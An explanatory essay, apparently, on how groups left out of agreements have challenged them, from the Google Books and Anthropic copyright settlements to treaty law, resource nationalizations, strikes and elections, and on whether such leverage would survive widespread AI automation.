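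About 6,800 class members opted out of the Google Books settlement, and hundreds of people and organizations wrote to the court, many of them to object. The French and German governments opposed the settlement, and some academic authors argued that they cared more about reaching readers than about royalties. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in March 2011. He thought a court could settle a dispute over past scanning, but this deal would also have set up a future business. Copyright owners who had never heard of the deal would have lost control of their books by staying silent. Google would also have been the only company with rights to the many books whose owners nobody could find. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do with those books, and that most of the concerns would shrink if the deal covered only owners who opted in.

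The two sides never agreed on an opt-in version. The publishers settled separately in 2012, and in 2013 Chin ruled that Google's scanning was fair use, which requires no permission. An appeals court agreed in 2015. The authors kept their rights over future sales but got nothing for the scanning. Defeating an agreement helps an excluded group only if what it gets without a deal is better than the terms it rejects.

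### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled the next year that training AI on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy its pirated copies.

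When he explained his preliminary approval of the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Alsup noted that the court in the Google case had objected to the release of future claims. Under the Anthropic settlement, authors give up only claims over past copying. They can still sue over anything Anthropic's models produce, or over the company's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward.

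The settlement covers only the 482,460 books on a fixed list. To be listed, a book needed a standard catalogue number and timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office.

| Group | Position | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and publishers of listed books | In the class | Claim money, object, or opt out and sue alone |
| Owners of downloaded books not on the list | Outside it | Keep their claims, but not object |
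| Anthropic's own staff, and staff of federal agencies and the court | Outside it, even if they wrote a listed book | Keep their claims, but not object |
| People who wrote websites, articles or comments | Outside it | Nothing under this settlement |

Registration made ownership easier to prove and allowed authors to seek fixed damages without showing what they had lost. But most countries don't require authors to register, so requiring it tended to exclude foreigners. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the class. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that outsiders had no standing to object and had lost nothing. This is legally correct, but an owner who didn't register in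 time usually has to prove an actual loss, which could be as little as the price of one copy.

None of the class representatives was a publisher, although publishers and authors would be dividing the money. Alsup had thought this might become a problem during the claims process. No objector challenged the representatives, and the plan let each author and publisher follow their contract or, for most kinds of book, choose an even split.

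Notices reached about 506,000 possible class members. Only 350 validly opted out, which removed 1,802 books from the settlement, and 54 people or companies sent objections or comments. Many complained that $3,000 a book was too little. Damages at trial could have ranged from $200 to $150,000 a book, or from about $96 million to $72 billion for the whole list, but the class could also have lost. Others wanted Anthropic to delete its models or credit its sources. Seven objectors spoke at the May hearing, most for two minutes each, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Final approval of class settlement hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026). Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection.

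She was more flexible about missed deadlines. She let two co-authors opt out late. One of them lived in Mexico, could not understand the notice in English and had suffered a stroke. She refused the same request from an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills who had received several letters. She also protected the class by awarding its lawyers only about $102 million, after they had asked first for $300 million and then for $187.5 million.

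She gave final approval on July 20, 2026. No class member appealed in time, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), and the only two appeals came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. Owners had claimed 449,731 books, or about 93 percent of the list. The first payment was to be about $2,204 a book and, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, should go out in the week of November 23. Anthropic owes another $450 million by September 2027, which should add roughly $930 a book before interest.

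Few lawsuits find and pay absent people this well. But those people had registered property, a lawsuit that could have cost the company far more, and a judge who could reject the deal. A call-centre worker who loses her job because a company lawfully buys AI has no such claim to give up, so nobody needs to include her in a settlement.

### Customers who challenge a private agreement

Outsiders can also sue on the grounds that an agreement is illegal. Consumers had no part in the drug-patent settlements in *Actavis*, for example, but the regulator could still challenge such deals under antitrust law.

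On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the alleged agreement took shape mainly on September 12. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers also cite a statement that senior staff at several laboratories signed in July. The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for rules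 or an antitrust exemption.

The subscribers have to prove that the companies agreed. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may only share an opinion, and Amodei's request for a government waiver suggests he thought cooperation still needed permission. No ruling had appeared by early December.

A class could threaten the companies with large damages even if each subscriber lost little. Suppose 50 million people pay $240 a year and prove that a slowdown made the service worth a tenth less. They would have lost $1.2 billion a year, and antitrust law would triple that to $3.6 billion in damages. The proposed class includes only paying subscribers in the United States. If a slowdown would make everyone safer, these subscribers could win compensation by ending an agreement that helped people outside the class.

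This route also works mainly against private deals. If Congress passed a law approving a slowdown or a division of AI profits, the companies could cite it as a defense. Outsiders would then need a constitutional argument, as newcomers to Alaska had in *Zobel*.

### States that did not sign a treaty

A state outside a treaty has a stronger legal position than most individuals. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state without its consent. The state must accept a duty in writing (Article 35), but its consent to a right is presumed (Article 36). Under Article 37, the parties normally need the third state's consent to change a duty it has accepted, but they can withdraw a right unless they meant it to be irrevocable without that state's consent. A poor country that will receive yearly payments under other countries' AI treaty should therefore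 ask the parties to state in the treaty that its right to the payments cannot be revoked without its consent.

The rule is older than the convention, and it has protected a small state from much larger ones. After the First World War, France argued that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished customs-free zones near Geneva, which earlier treaties had guaranteed to Switzerland. Switzerland had not signed the Treaty of Versailles. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the treaty's article on the zones bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had agreed to it, and France had to move its customs posts back.

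Two exceptions could matter for AI. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes part of customary law, and other countries say this has happened with the seabed. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member, because they all agreed to that when they joined. In 2001 it ordered all of them to make financing terrorism a crime. To impose a worldwide limit on AI training through the council, the United States and China would need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

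The treaty rule also doesn't protect a country from the practical effects of other countries' agreements. Switzerland had existing treaty rights that the court could enforce, but a country that wants to buy chips usually has no right to them. A group of suppliers can therefore refuse to sell without breaking the rule.

### How new governments reopened old concessions

An agreement sometimes binds a government whose people never had a chance to refuse it. In the 1950s and 1960s, many newly independent countries found that colonial rulers had signed away their oil and minerals for decades. In 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, which recognized the "permanent sovereignty" of peoples and nations over their natural resources. It accepted that governments could nationalize foreign companies for public purposes if they paid "appropriate compensation." But it also called on states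 to honour investment agreements that sovereign states had freely made.

That distinction helped Zambia. The British South Africa Company had collected royalties on the territory's copper under treaties with African rulers from around 1900. In 1964, just before independence, the incoming government argued that the king who had signed the main treaties had no authority over the area where the copper was. The company gave up its royalties for £4 million, half of which Britain paid. As in *Hansberry*, the objection was that the signatory did not represent the people who lost under the agreement.

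Libya had a weaker case in the 1970s because it had been independent when it signed its oil concessions. After it nationalized two American companies' interests, an arbitrator ruled in 1977 that it had broken its contracts. Libya settled by giving the companies $152 million worth of oil.

A government that reopens a deal also needs to run the assets it takes over and find buyers for what they produce. Iran nationalized its British-controlled oil industry in 1951, but a boycott cut off most of its sales, and American and British intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister in 1953. Zambia took majority control of its copper mines in 1969. Copper prices fell a few years later, and the country went deeply into debt.

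Governments could probably reopen some AI contracts in the same way. The invented country that reserved a third of its electricity for an AI company could take the electricity back, since a dam can't move abroad. Seizing the data centres would be less useful because the company could delete its models remotely and the chips would soon be out of date.

### Pressure from outside the agreement

A group without a legal claim can try to make the agreement less valuable to the parties, for example by ending its dependence on them. European governments worried about relying on GPS, the American military's satellite navigation system, so they built their own, Galileo. It took well over a decade and cost more than €10 billion. A bloc of countries might similarly build its own AI or adapt an open model from China. It could do this only if someone would sell it chips, and would benefit only if an older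 or weaker system were good enough.

Excluded groups can withhold what the parties need. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within a month, China had suspended the controls for a year, and the United States had suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Such a threat weakens with time because buyers look for other sources. Congress authorized the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, about a month after Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States in October 1973.

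Workers can also contest an agreement by striking. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under their new contract, studios can't treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it. The strike worked because studios couldn't make enough new shows without the writers.

Voters can elect a government that promises to reject the terms. Evo Morales won Bolivia's presidency in 2005 after promising to take control of its natural gas. He decreed this in May 2006, and within six months the foreign companies had signed new contracts that gave the state more. Greek voters had less success in 2015, when about 61 percent rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum. Greece's banks had closed for lack of money, and eight days after the vote the government agreed to a new programme of cuts. The companies in Bolivia wanted to keep their wells,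 whereas Greece urgently needed a loan. Foreigners, such as call-centre workers abroad, can't vote out the governments that signed the deal.

Rebellion is the most desperate route. The Panguna copper mine, on the island of Bougainville, was one of Papua New Guinea's largest sources of income, but local landowners received little of the money and suffered most of the pollution. In 1988 some of them began blowing up the mine's power lines, and the mine closed the next year. The civil war that followed killed thousands of people, perhaps as many as 20,000. Bougainville gained its own government, and in 2019 almost 98 percent of voters chose independence. The landowners had overturned the agreement, but the mine was still closed three decades later and its copper earned no one any income.

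### Whether these routes would survive advanced AI

Most of these methods worked because the parties needed something from the people they had left out. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need, even if no AI seeks power for itself. A modern state relies on its people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the work and fighting, officials lose practical reasons to keep people content. Each replacement may look sensible, and a government that refuses may fall behind its rivals.

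*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil in countries where rulers live off resource income. Such rulers need little from their citizens, so they often neglect schools and rights. If a government collects 80 percent of its revenue from wages, a general strike quickly cuts off most of its income. If it collects 5 percent from wages and the rest from automated companies, it can hold out until the strikers can't afford food.

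Replacing soldiers with machines could matter as much to excluded groups as losing wages. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Part of their explanation is that soldiers and police are more likely to refuse orders when the crowd is peaceful, an advantage that protesters would lose if armed drones took over those roles.

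| Route | What it depends on | How advanced AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Going to court | Governments and companies that obey judges | They may have less to fear from ignoring them |
| Reopening a contract | Control of land, electricity or minerals | Foreign owners can switch off the AI itself |
| Building a rival system | Chips, money and time | The leaders may improve too fast to catch |
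| Withholding chips or energy | Buyers with no other source | AI may help to design substitutes |
| Strikes | Work that employers can't replace | Machines do the work |
| Elections | Officials who accept defeat | They no longer need voters' work or taxes |
| Rebellion | Soldiers who may refuse to fight | Machines do the fighting |

The political power of retired people is weak evidence that people would have such power in a society where hardly anyone works. Retirees are among the most influential voters in many democracies, although they produce little and don't serve in the army. But the governments that protect them also depend on millions of workers who expect to become pensioners.

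The comparison with oil is also less certain than it looks. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that greater reliance on natural resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross disagrees and thinks oil has made dictatorships more durable since the 1970s. Norway, the usual example of an oil-rich country that stayed democratic, had strong institutions before it found oil. Drago and Laine think this timing matters, so they want societies to strengthen democracy and spread control of AI before people lose their leverage.

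AI might also help excluded groups. A village that can't afford a lawyer might use a cheap model to read a 400-page contract and draft an objection. Rival AI powers might compete for allies, as they do now. Automation may also be slow or incomplete, so electricians and chip technicians could keep a lot of bargaining power even after clerks had lost theirs. These arguments are fairly persuasive for the next several years, when companies will still need people to build and run their systems. They are much weaker if machines eventually do nearly all useful work, because the village would then have no way to make anyone consider even a well-written objection.

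Courts and elections might last longest, because officials often follow rules out of habit and belief as well as fear. But nobody has tested whether those habits would survive for fifty years in a state that no longer needed its people, so an excluded group that has leverage today would be unwise to assume it will still have it later.

### Clauses that make revision orderly

Negotiators can give outsiders a better option than sabotage by letting them join the agreement later. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and any UN member may join. But a country that joins later can vote only if it does substantial scientific research in Antarctica. India sent expeditions and gained a vote in 1983. That same year, Malaysia began campaigning at the United Nations against the treaty, which it saw as a rich countries' club. The members opened their meetings somewhat, and Malaysia joined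 in 2011. Nearly 60 countries now belong, but only 29 have a vote, since most of the others can't or don't pay for the research. An AI treaty that gave votes only to countries with advanced laboratories would also leave poorer members without a vote.

New members are easier to admit if money has already been set aside for them. In the example of a $50 billion fund for 500 million residents, holding back a tenth would reduce each resident's yearly payment from $100 to $90. If the parties later decided to include the two million call-centre workers, the $5 billion reserve would pay each of them $2,500 a year without cutting the residents' payments further. Shareholders in the Alaska Native corporations had no such reserve, so to admit new members they had to vote to dilute their own shares.

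Agreements can also set dates when the parties must reconsider the terms. The effect of these dates depends heavily on what happens if the parties can't agree on new terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. States without nuclear weapons could use that decision to press the nuclear powers for concessions, including a promise to conclude a ban on nuclear tests. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. They still hold reviews every five years, but the treaty now continues whatever happens at them. The reviews in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document.

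An AI settlement that continues by default favours whoever is satisfied with the current terms. One that expires by default gives everyone a veto over renewal, but the people who depend on its payments would suffer most if it lapsed. A compromise is to continue the payments but suspend something the powerful parties value, such as a tax freeze, until they agree on new terms.

The chance of revision makes promises less reliable, which can stop people from investing. Suppose a company is considering a data centre that costs $10 billion and would earn $1 billion a year for 30 years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, those earnings are worth about $11.3 billion today, so the company would build it. The table adds a review with a 50 percent chance of cutting the earnings by the largest amount allowed.

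| First review | Largest cut allowed | Value of expected earnings | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $11.3 billion | Yes |
| After 10 years | One-half | $10.1 billion | Barely |
| After 5 years | One-half | $9.4 billion | No |
| After 5 years | One-fifth | $10.5 billion | Yes |

Investors prefer a late review, but excluded groups may need an early one. If a group could cost the parties $40 billion a year by withholding its labour, and automation reduces that cost by a fifth each year, the threat is worth about $13 billion after five years and $4 billion after ten. An early review that can make only limited changes would probably suit both sides best.

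States face a similar conflict. A country that gave up its most advanced AI projects in return for yearly payments would fear a review, because by then it might be too far behind to restart them. Poor beneficiaries would also fear losing what they already have. The parties could allow reviews to add members and raise minimum payments, but require the recipients' consent for any cut. That would formally protect the recipients, though the paying companies would want a ceiling on the increases before they signed.
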